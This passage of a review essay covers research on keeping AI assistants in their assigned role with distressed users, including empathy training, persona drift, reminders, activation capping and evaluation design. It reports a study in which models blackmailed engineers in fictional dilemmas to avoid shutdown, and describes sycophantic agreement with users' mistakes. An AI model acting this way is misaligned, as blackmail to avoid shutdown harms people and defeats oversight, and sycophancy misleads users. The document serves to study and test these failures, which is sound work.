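Shi and colleagues found clearer losses in a small experiment of their own. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards mainly for empathy, and its counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its grade-school mathematics score didn't change, but its scores for trivia and honesty under pressure each fell by about six points. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because this was a single run with one model. Still, the experiment shows that good mathematics scores, which both other teams reported, don't rule out losses in honesty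 and factual recall. Shi and colleagues recommend testing rewards that score empathy and correctness together.

### Training the character instead of the reply

A developer can also try to shape the assistant's general character, hoping it will behave well in situations the training didn't cover. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest including training examples of people who disagree warmly and honestly, as skilled therapists do. These would give the model evidence that the same character can be kind and still correct people.

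*Preventative steering* is meant to keep training from adding an unwanted trait. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first find a direction in a model's activations for a trait such as sycophancy, much as Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis. They then add that direction to the activations while fine-tuning the model on data that would normally make it more sycophantic. Since the added direction already makes the model's output more sycophantic, the model can fit the data with less change to its weights. When they stop adding the direction after training, the model is less sycophantic than it would have been after ordinary fine-tuning.

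This method could help with warm conversations. A team could add the sycophancy direction while training a model on kind replies, then check whether the model still sounds kind and corrects sad users' mistakes more often. If the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap heavily, the method might also remove some of the warmth.

Anthropic has also tried to teach its models the reasons for behaving well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a more serious failure, in which models facing fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas made the blackmail rare but didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. *AI Safety at the Frontier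 Paper Highlights of May and June* points out that such training also makes the test less informative.

Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, cutting the model's own misbehavior on the test to about zero even though the training examples showed it advising someone else. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AI systems that behave well, cut misbehavior by more than a factor of three. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice examples work because they teach ethical reasoning as well as correct answers.

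Something similar might work for upset users. A model could learn why a despairing developer still needs the patch, and why agreeing with a sad person's mistake doesn't help them. But the blackmail experiments don't show that this training would work, because they concern a different kind of failure.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results. Researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its post-training. The harm from the bad documents tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, the good documents led to much the same scores as the bad ones. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the model and the documents were different.

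In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to anticipate how its training will affect its models' alignment. A model that has learned to be kind and accurate in counselling conversations might still stop working on a bug, or agree with a mistaken diagnosis of it, when a despairing developer writes to it in a code editor.

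## Can reminders or changes to a model's activations keep it in its role?

A company that builds a coding assistant on another firm's model often can't retrain the model, but it can write the system prompt and repeat parts of it later in the conversation. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can also change the activations while the model is writing. Both methods are used during the conversation, so they can help even if training never covered a developer despairing over a failing test.

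### Why a system prompt loses its hold

A system prompt normally stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, but its influence can fade. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. One copy might have to reply in French, while the other had to be very happy and respond with joy. At each round, the team replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program checked whether the answer was in French.

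The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats and facts to remember. Across 200 conversations, Meta's Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt less and less. It also gradually began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen, apparently by picking up the pattern from the partner's messages. In the example, the French-speaking copy would start to sound joyful. A frightened user might influence a model's tone in a similar way, though few people express an emotion as consistently as a chatbot instructed to be happy.

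Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was *attention*, the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share of these weights, which add up to 1, stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the growing text were only diluting the prompt, the share would have fallen steadily with every token. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the drop occurs because the language model's own words stay close to the system prompt in activation space, while a user can introduce words from anywhere in that space. The measurements show that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it fall together, but they don't establish that one causes the other.

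Their remedy, *split-softmax*, replaces π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so the total stays 1. With k = ½, a share of 0.25 becomes 0.5. When the two methods lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by similar amounts, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation, while repeating the system prompt worked better later. Applying either method more strongly kept the model closer to its instructions but lowered its test score.

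Llama 2 is now several generations old, but *DIAL* (2026) reports a similar decline. Researchers told a model once, in the first user message, to bring a concept into its replies, and then made ten requests. By the tenth reply, the instruction had almost no effect.

### When the system prompt goes missing

An assistant can also lose its role because the software around it stops sending the system prompt. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When Paul's user greeted it on the chat service Discord in February 2026, the agent replied as if the greeting were for somebody else, referred to Paul in the third person, and said it had no direct access to Discord.

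The failure occurred because the software included Paul's description in the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model still had the whole conversation, including everything it had said as Paul. Before the greeting, the agent had also received a series of automatic messages asking it to check whether anything needed doing, and Fraile Navarro first suspected that this repetition had made the model lose the persona. But in 46 tests with Paul's description in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation, the failure never occurred.

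Fraile Navarro then tested the two arrangements. When the software sent the description only on the first turn, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as someone else. When it sent the description on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. One automatic message was enough to cause the problem, and 15 made it no more likely. However, in all 20 sessions tested without the description straight after a conversation with a person, the model kept the persona when that conversation was full of Paul's character. Conversation history can therefore keep a persona going for a while, but not reliably. Restoring the description at the next test message prevented the problem in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

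An agent could also seem to recover without becoming Paul again. When the user objected, as in the original incident, 13 of the 37 affected agents returned to normal conversation. In follow-up tests, Fraile Navarro asked 18 apparently recovered agents, "who am I talking to right now?" One answered primarily as Paul, and the others answered primarily as Claude. By comparison, all 17 agents that still had the description answered primarily as Paul. These counts use categories that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed, but the original categories gave nearly the same result.

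The study covers one model and one software set-up, and none of its users were upset. But it suggests that when a coding assistant starts discussing a developer's self-worth, the instruction to repair code may simply have disappeared. Without that instruction, the model is a general assistant again, and comforting the developer is part of its job. A company can check for this by logging what its software sends to the model. In one such log, Fraile Navarro found that the system prompt had shrunk from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first and second turns.

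### Reminding the model who it is

If the system prompt is still there but losing influence, the obvious remedy is to repeat it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, using four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The model under test played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend, an empathetic listener who asked short questions. The student was not in distress, and the model under test was imitating a person rather than working as an assistant.

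After every four turns, four models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms of ADHD, giving a total score from 0 to 54. With no reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end, so the student had lost most of the assigned traits.

| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 26.6 to 26.9 | 10.6 to 10.9 | 22–27% |
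| The whole persona description again | 26.2 to 26.3 | 12.9 to 13.2 | 35–38% |
| An instruction about the behavior that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when the reminders could begin to have an effect. Over the whole conversation, students with specific instructions still lost 7.7 points on average, compared with 19.9 for those with no reminders. That is 61% less, a large improvement but smaller than the 87% measured after the second rating.

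A separate model wrote the specific instructions. It compared the latest ratings with the first ones from the same conversation, and if the total had moved by more than about 4.3 points, it wrote two to four sentences about how the student should behave in the current situation. When Leins and colleagues used the same test for drift to decide when to send the fixed reminders, these worked no better overall than reminders sent on a schedule.

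Specific wording may not fully explain the difference, because the specific instructions had other advantages. The monitor saw the recent conversation and the ratings for the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so it could coach the student on what would be scored. Leins and colleagues also never sent specific instructions on a fixed schedule, so they can't fully separate the effect of the content from that of the timing.

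The reminders' effects were brief, partly because the software was designed to remove each reminder after one reply. When the researchers repeated the whole persona on a schedule, ratings rose by an average of 0.82 points from one measurement to the next if a reminder came between them, and fell by an average of 5.19 points if none did. The average fall includes the steep decline at the start, so it exaggerates the contrast.

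If the coding assistant comforts the developer without addressing the code, a monitor could send it a specific reminder, such as "Your last reply discussed the developer's career but not the failing test. Acknowledge the worry in one sentence, then give the next step." But the same reminder would be dangerous if the developer had just mentioned suicide. A monitor that measures only how far a reply strays from the task can't distinguish the two cases, so it would need a separate rule for emergencies.

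### An anchor and a placebo

In the ContextEcho study of long coding sessions, Ding and colleagues also tested a reminder, which they call an *anchor*. They inserted it once, after the session and before the test question. It is about 78 tokens long and begins with a statement that the model is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. A request for a one-line computer command follows, with an example. The persona in this study was the models' default assistant manner, and the sessions were ordinary work rather than conversations with upset users.

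The anchor brought nearly all the models close to the top of the 0-to-3 scale for assistant-like answers. This is not very surprising, because some of the questions were about the model's preferences, and the anchor included an instruction not to have any.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the anchor's content mattered by building a placebo with the same structure that didn't mention the model's identity. It used requests for bare unit conversions, such as two kilometres into metres. They tried both on Claude Sonnet 5, and also tested strict output formats not included in the anchor, including data tables and lists of reversed words.

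| Text inserted | Assistant-like answers, 0 to 3 | Correct output format |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 | 82.1% |
| Unit-conversion placebo | 2.00 | 89.4% |
| Anchor | 2.91 | 90.2% |

The anchor improved formatting by 8.1 percentage points, but the placebo did almost as well. A short, tidy exchange on any topic seems to be enough to get a model to follow a format. The anchor's content did affect how the model talked about itself, and on that measure the anchor beat the placebo by about 0.9 points. But it did no better than stating its instructions twice, once before the session and once just before the question, which scored 2.99.

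Separate tests of the anchor's two parts show that a reminder about character may not be enough to keep a model on task. When given only the identity statement, models described themselves as assistants again but followed the one-line command format only about 30% of the time. Ding and colleagues think the models took the statement as permission to add explanations. When given only the command example, models followed the format about 95% of the time but kept expressing preferences. In another comparison, repeating the session's original goal word for word did not keep the model's answers assistant-like as the session went on, whereas the anchor still worked about 100 messages later.

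A reminder for the coding assistant should therefore cover both the role and the next piece of work. Its position may matter too. On all four Anthropic models tested, the anchor in a recent user message outperformed similar identity instructions in the system prompt by 0.15 to 0.43 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that models give recent exchanges more weight. If so, a developer's latest distressed message also gets more weight than the company's instructions.

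### How activation capping works

Reminders still depend on the model attending to them. A developer with access to the model's internals can instead change its activations at every token, so the effect doesn't depend on an earlier message. In the ten-turn *DIAL* test, this kind of steering kept the concept's score at 0.69 on the last turn, compared with 0.16 without steering, though the score had fallen from 1.13 on the second turn.

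Lu and colleagues developed a more selective method called *activation capping*. It uses the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles, and changes the activations only when they fall below a chosen level:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the axis, and τ (tau) is the threshold. The *projection* ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations point towards the assistant. The arithmetic is simplest if v is a unit vector (length 1).

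Suppose the projection is 2 and τ is 5. Then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, and subtracting −3 times v adds 3v to the activations, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, min(7 − 5, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. So although the method is called a cap, here it sets a lower limit on how much the model resembles the assistant, and no upper limit.

An example with only two activations also shows what the cap leaves unchanged. Let v be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (2, 1), so the projection of h onto v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding 3v gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. The value in the direction at right angles to v, (0.8, −0.6), is 1 both before and after. A real model has thousands of activations, so most of the information at a layer, such as which line of code rounds too early, could in principle survive the change. But later layers work from the altered activations, so the reply can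 still change in ways that are hard to predict.

Capping a single layer was not enough to be useful. The best settings capped eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers (56 to 71). To choose the threshold, Lu and colleagues tried four percentiles of the projections of 912,000 responses from their role-playing experiments, in which the models answered as themselves or as other characters. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving the models' abilities.

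That threshold was also close to the average projection of the ordinary assistant. If ordinary replies are spread evenly around their average, about half of them would fall below the threshold. The cap would then pull back the strange replies but also slightly adjust many normal ones.

### What capping achieved

On a test of how often an assigned persona leads to harmful answers, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. The original rates were between 65% and 89% for the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts.

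The team checked for side effects with four benchmarks: 541 instruction-following problems, 1,400 general-knowledge questions, 1,000 math problems, and 171 items from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken "soft skills". The chosen settings did not reduce performance overall, and some settings improved it slightly on some tests.

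They also used these tests to choose the settings from many combinations of layers and thresholds. A combination chosen this way tends to look better on the tests used to select it than on new ones. None of the four benchmarks combined an upset user with a technical task. A model that recognises emotions well in a test can still sound cold to the developer or stop working on the bug.

The replayed conversations are more relevant to users who become emotional. When the user who had grown attached to Llama expressed suicidal thoughts, the capped model recognised them as a sign of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim that its reply was the best possible. The replay reused the original user's messages, but a real user who had received the more careful replies might have written something else, grown less attached, or become frustrated and left. The replay therefore shows that capping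 changes individual replies, but it doesn't show how a whole relationship would develop.

### The default assistant may have the wrong job

Capping keeps a model near its default character, but that may not keep it in its assigned role. Of the five possible replies to the developer, a cap seems most likely to prevent the confidant reply, since claims of a special bond appeared in conversations where the projection had fallen. The comfort reply could still come from a kind, professional assistant that no longer addresses the bug. There is also little reason to expect a cap to stop an assistant from counselling, since therapists and consultants are already close to the assistant end of the axis.

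For roles that differ from the default, a cap might work against the company's instructions. Claude's ordinary assistant identity had replaced Paul, so pushing the model towards that identity would not have brought Paul back. A company that wants a sarcastic game character or a storyteller could have the same problem. However, one replay suggests that a capped model can still play a part. Qwen still accepted the role of information broker, but it refused the user's unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

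A company could try building an axis for its own assistant's role. For a coding assistant, it would collect good replies, including replies to upset developers, and compare the model's activations on them with its activations on replies where it abandoned the code. Both groups would have to include warm replies. Otherwise, the axis might separate warm replies from cold ones instead of on-task replies from off-task ones.

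### Would a cap make the assistant cold?

A cap on the existing axis doesn't necessarily remove warmth, because the default character already has some. In Llama, that character was close to traits such as "patient" and "supportive". In Qwen, empathetic roles, such as counsellor and caregiver, differed from blunter ones, such as hacker and spy, mainly along another direction. Lu and colleagues are tentative about what that direction means, but the finding suggests that a model can become more empathetic without moving far from the assistant.

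The risk may be greater for creative work. "Dramatic" and "enigmatic" were among the traits furthest from the assistant end of Qwen's axis, so a cap could make it harder for a user to get that style. *Many Are My Names* suggests that role-play and story-writing share some of the same mechanisms. If so, a cap that prevents unwanted role-play could also make fiction flatter. None of the four benchmarks tested creative writing.

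A company could turn the cap off when a user asks for a story, but it would need a way to recognise those requests. An upset user who presents a personal crisis as fiction would be especially hard to classify.

### The axis can recover while the behavior doesn't

Ding and colleagues came close to testing the method independently. They had Qwen 3 32B read part of a long coding session, then pushed its activations back along the axis that Lu and colleagues had published. The projection onto that axis recovered smoothly as they pushed harder, but the model's answers did not become more assistant-like, and their score fell slightly, by 0.24 on the 0-to-3 scale.

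This doesn't refute activation capping, because Ding and colleagues used a different method and measured a much milder change in behavior. They added a fixed amount at layer 32, while Lu and colleagues capped activations at eight later layers, and only when the projection was low. But the result shows that the projection can return to normal without the behavior doing so. *Many Are My Names* treats its own version of the axis cautiously, using it only as a measuring scale and not as the one true direction for the assistant.

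Lu and colleagues tested models in which every part of the network processes every token, and they turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. They did not test reasoning models, *mixture-of-experts* models (which send each token through only some of their parts), or the most capable commercial systems. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a cap at every token would also affect that private reasoning, including any consideration of whether the user is in danger.

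Capping also makes the projection less useful as a warning. At the capped layers, the formula keeps every reading at or above the threshold, whether the assistant fixes the developer's test, ignores it or gives the wrong patch. Anyone who uses the method has to check the replies directly.

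## How can one test whether an assistant stays in its role?

A single reply to an upset developer doesn't show much, because the assistant might have failed the same task if the developer had been calm. Shi and colleagues kept each question fixed while they changed the mood, but they didn't test long conversations. Lu and colleagues ran long conversations but changed the topic along with the mood. A company testing its own coding assistant needs to keep the task fixed while changing the mood, and to run each conversation for several turns.

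### Writing the conversations

The tasks should have a result that a program can check, as the failing invoice test does. Deleting "They're about to fire me. I feel worthless" from the developer's message wouldn't produce a fair calm version, because those sentences add a fact about the developer's life as well as a feeling. The deletion would change topic and tone together. Four versions can separate them. Each has the same code and error message, followed by one of these sentences:

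| | Calm | Distressed |
|---|---|---|
| About the work | "I've checked the inputs twice." | "I've checked the inputs twice and I'm going to scream." |
| About the developer's life | "My job ends on Friday." | "My job ends on Friday and I'm terrified." |

Suppose the assistant fixes 80% of bugs in the calm work version and 78% in the distressed one, but 75% in the calm personal version and 65% in the distressed one (invented figures). Distress then lowers the fix rate by 2 points when the user talks only about work and by 10 when the job loss comes up. A researcher who tested only the calm work version and the distressed personal version would find a 15-point drop and might attribute all of it to the user's mood.

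The distressed sentences are longer, so the calm versions need a few extra neutral words to match their length. The emotional sentences should come before the code in half the tasks and after it in the other half, because position affected some scores in tests by Shi and colleagues. Somebody who hasn't seen the labels should also check that both versions contain the same facts and that the distressed ones sound distressed.

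The test should include a later user message that returns to the task, such as "Anyway, it still says 99.99." Without this message, a tester can't tell whether an assistant that spent one turn comforting the user has paused the task or dropped it. The assistant has only paused if it now fixes the rounding, but it has dropped the task if it goes on discussing self-worth.

The tester can write the user's messages in advance or have another model improvise them. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) used fixed messages in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, most with several turns. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side, and each of 25 models wrote all the assistant's replies. Fixed messages suit a paired comparison, because an improvising user might reveal more facts when angry than when calm. But fixed messages can't adapt to the assistant's replies,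 so the team had to check that the later messages still made sense.

A test should include some conversations in which continuing the task would be wrong, and it should vary danger separately from tone. It therefore needs calm users in danger, such as one who cheerfully mentions a huge dose of a painkiller, and furious users who are safe. *DistressBench*, like Transluce's test, contains only users in crisis, so it can measure missed emergencies but not false alarms.

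False alarms matter because most upset users are not in danger. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 upset users are in danger, and an assistant sends a crisis script to 9 of them and to 5% of the other 990. About 50 of the 59 people who receive the script don't need it.

### Four scores instead of one

The test should record four things about each conversation:

- *Task result*: does the code pass its tests at the end?
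- *Role*: did the assistant remain the assistant its company intended? A checklist can ask whether it claimed a human past, promised to be there forever, or took on work outside its job.
- *Acknowledgement*: did it respond to the feeling the user expressed? One apt sentence should earn full credit, so that longer replies gain nothing.
- *Danger*: did it respond properly to an emergency, and did it avoid treating a safe user as an emergency?

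Averaging these scores would hide the trade-off the test is meant to find. An assistant that fixes 90% of bugs and acknowledges 50% of feelings has the same average as one that fixes 60% and acknowledges 80%. If a company replaced the first with the second, a third fewer bugs would be fixed, but the average would stay the same.

*DistressBench* shows that scores on such measures can differ widely. The median model met 85.2% of the criteria for compassion but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Even when models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of conversations. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these cases and found that only 5.5% offered no route to human help, so most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice.

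Splitting the task score into parts can also show why it fell. In a travel-planning test, *PersonaChatBench* (2026) calculated the score by multiplying the share of trip details with a recorded choice by the quality of those choices. With a neutral traveller, 78.8% of the details had a recorded choice, but with a sceptical traveller who kept comparing options, only 53.2% did. The quality of the recorded choices hardly changed. A developer who saw only the total might try to improve the assistant's judgment, when the actual problem was that more details were left without a recorded choice.

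### A worked comparison

Here is an invented result for 200 coding tasks, each attempted once with a neutral user and once with a distressed one. None of the users is in danger, so the assistant should complete every task.

| | Distressed version succeeds | Distressed version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral version succeeds** | 130 | 24 |
| **Neutral version fails** | 10 | 36 |

The assistant completes 154 neutral tasks (77%) and 140 distressed ones (70%), a net loss of 7 points. *McNemar's test* estimates how easily chance could produce such a difference. It uses only the 34 tasks on which the two versions disagree, because the other 166 tell us nothing about the direction of the effect. If tone made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b = 24 and c = 10, the statistic is

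χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 14² / 34 = 196 / 34 ≈ 5.8

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that if tone had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious formula that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here that gives 169/34, or about 5.0, and a p-value of about 0.03. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, calculates the coin-toss probability exactly, which also gives about 0.02 here.

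Pairing matters because tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If the tester had used 200 tasks for neutral users and a different 200 for distressed ones, and got the same 77% and 70%, the p-value would be about 0.11, because one group might have been given harder bugs by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of 16, whereas the paired design gives a loss of between 1 and 13. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever practical, because they reduce uncertainty without extra questions when the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together.

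The test doesn't show why the 24 tasks failed, so somebody has to read the responses. The assistant may have offered comfort but no patch in some, and a wrong patch in others. Language models also vary between attempts, so the tester should run the neutral version twice to see how many outcomes change when the tone doesn't. Testing several moods requires a stricter threshold for significance. With six moods, a common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, so a p-value of 0.02 would no longer count as significant.

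### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Fixed messages can't test a long negotiation over a refund, so developers usually have a second model play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared such simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The study used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent in every conversation. Each participant played the customer in four tasks. The study grouped participants by country and, within the United States, by age and dialect, and recruited about 40 people for most groups.

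In runs without human participants, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time across all 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. This 9-point difference is larger than the 7-point loss in the worked example, so changing simulators between the neutral and distressed runs could create or hide the whole effect.

To compare simulated users with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those where the agent had succeeded in none of five simulated runs to those where it had succeeded in all five. They then calculated

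error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with simulated usersᵢ|

where wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at level i. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 points. The overall success rates look much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated users, because errors in opposite directions cancel. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On those with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0%.

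Luck may explain part of the first gap. The team used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to represent the simulated users, and a task that failed five times might well succeed in a sixth run. But luck is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, since the success rate in repeated runs would tend to rise towards the overall average of about 68%.

Simulated users also represented some people less accurately than others. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). If people signal distress differently in different dialects, a test that simulates users in only one standard dialect could miss the users whom the assistant misreads most.

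The politeness of simulated users is a more obvious problem for a test about anger. They included a "please", a "thank you", an apology or similar in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks and found an even larger difference. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. People also sent far more short messages and were more likely to complain, for example "This is ridiculous", where a simulator would politely try another approach. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the most favourable simulators.

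Telling a simulator to behave more like a person doesn't reliably fix this. When Zhou and colleagues tried it on 50 tasks, some features became more realistic, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with the narrower instruction to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the worst-represented groups.

The people in both studies were also acting, following written instructions about imaginary orders. Even the human results may therefore understate how strongly a customer reacts when they need a missing refund to pay rent.

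Simulations can still be useful for measuring an assistant's character. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* measured 14 humanlike behaviors in simulated conversations. In a follow-up study with 1,101 people, these measurements predicted how humanlike users found the models. A simulator might therefore show which assistant is more likely to act as a confidant, even if it gives the wrong success rate for refunds. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the main conclusions.

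### Asking the assistant about itself

A questionnaire is an easy way to check a persona, but a model can describe its role correctly and then fail to act on it. For example, the tester could interrupt the conversation and ask the assistant how strongly it agrees that it is a professional coding tool.

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model described itself in a questionnaire, and observers assessed what it wrote. Over long conversations, the models' self-descriptions stayed stable but observers saw the assigned traits fade, so the questionnaire alone would have missed the drift.

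Other work also finds a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do. *The Personality Illusion* reports that giving a model a persona changed its answers about itself as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on its behavior. The gap may arise because researchers have been using questionnaires designed for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, therefore built a 300-item questionnaire based on how language models behave and gave it to 25 models, but it didn't predict their behavior either.

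*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) uses a questionnaire only as a first step. The persona answers 18 questions five times in shuffled order, and the median scores form its profile. It then makes choices in set scenarios and writes free-form answers, and the researchers measure how closely each matches the profile. A questionnaire used this way may help describe a persona at the start, but a tester who wants to know whether a coding assistant has become a confidant should look at what it writes to the developer.

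A test also needs to check whether the assistant starts in its role. In their study of reminders, Leins and colleagues measured drift from each model's first rating, which they note measures stability rather than fidelity to the intended persona. An assistant that acted as a confidant from its first reply onward would look stable, even if that was not its intended role.

### When the judge prefers warmth

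A program can run the invoice test, but researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply stayed in role or acknowledged a feeling. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that such a judge may mistake polite or emotional wording for higher quality and favour longer answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several.

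Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's ratings of an agent with those of the people who had talked to it. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more humanlike than the people did, by 55% of the scale, but rated its task completion slightly lower. A model that rates this way could give a comforting reply extra credit for both warmth and seeming natural, while overlooking some of the work that a plainer reply had done.

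A paired test removes some of a judge's errors. If the judge scores every reply too high by the same amount, the error cancels when the tester subtracts the score for the reply to the distressed user from the score for the reply to the neutral user. A preference for warmth doesn't cancel, because replies to distressed users are usually warmer, and this preference could hide a real loss in the quality of the work. A tester can check for it by giving the judge the same incorrect patch with and without a sympathetic opening sentence. The task score should be the same both times.

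Different judges can use the same scale very differently. In *CoMPASS*, the benchmark for behavior that encourages attachment to a chatbot, one judge scored 52.4% of turns as 0, while the other scored only 8.9% as 0. If every score above 0 counted as a problem, the first judge would flag about 48% of turns and the second about 91%. Testers can compare two assistants using scores from the same judge, but comparing scores from different judges tells them little.

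Specific questions seem to work better than overall impressions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) had people and a model mark checklist items as passed, failed or not applicable. To measure agreement, it used *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters when problems are rare. If two raters each mark 90% of replies as in role, they would agree on 82% of them by chance, so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. In the checklist study, agreement was 0.619 among people and 0.596 to 0.700 between people and the model, so the model's ratings matched people's about as closely as people's matched each other's.

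Rein and colleagues also checked the judges for *DistressBench*. They compared all 455 possible three-judge panels from their candidates with three clinicians' labels on 75 conversations. The best panel agreed with individual clinicians at 0.732, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.640. Another panel, which shared no judges with the best one, ranked the 25 models in almost the same order. But length still affected the ranking. The top model wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 for the models as a group, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. Some of the extra words may have been useful, since a safety plan takes space.

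The clinicians also labeled individual turns so that Rein and colleagues could measure whether models got worse during a conversation. They had agreed well about the final replies in the same conversations, but their agreement about individual turns was about 0.03, hardly better than chance, and the team withdrew the measure. Experts may likewise be unable to agree on the turn at which an assistant left its role. It is much easier to establish whether the assistant promised to stay forever, and in which turn.

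Human raters are an imperfect standard even for empathy. Shi and colleagues found that their raters used the scale very differently but usually agreed on which of two replies was more empathetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched those comparisons 79.7% of the time, while an automatic warmth score, based on whether a text sounds like something a friend would say, matched only 31.2%. For acknowledgement, testers may do better to have people compare two replies than to have them score each reply out of five.

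Even the task result can be debatable. Of the τ-bench conversations that failed the database check, people rated 70.6% as successful, and of those that passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The human rating isn't always right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that broke the rules. But a large disagreement is a reason to inspect the task before blaming the assistant.

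### What activations can add

If the tester has access to the model's internals, they can also measure each reply's position on the Assistant Axis. This doesn't require a judge and may reveal a shift too small to notice with a checklist. In a paired test, the tester would compare positions for the neutral and distressed versions of the same task, using the same model and layer.

The position on the axis can't replace the other scores, because kind wording alone may move it. If the role checklist flags a promise of lifelong friendship but the position hasn't moved, the axis doesn't capture something that matters to users.

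### Using real people's distress

Using real conversations would avoid the problem of polite, artificial customers, but the people who wrote them were asking for help and hadn't volunteered for research. Removing names may not be enough to protect their privacy, because details such as a dismissal, an illness and a small town can together identify someone. A controlled experiment would be even harder to justify if it assigned some people in crisis to an assistant that the researchers expected to do worse.

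Rein and colleagues used no real crisis transcripts or clinical records. They told their writers not to reproduce identifiable details from real cases, and they screened the finished conversations for personal information. Because the writers spent long periods with distressing material, they could decline tasks without penalty and had access to support. The team is withholding half of the conversations, partly to detect models trained on the published half.

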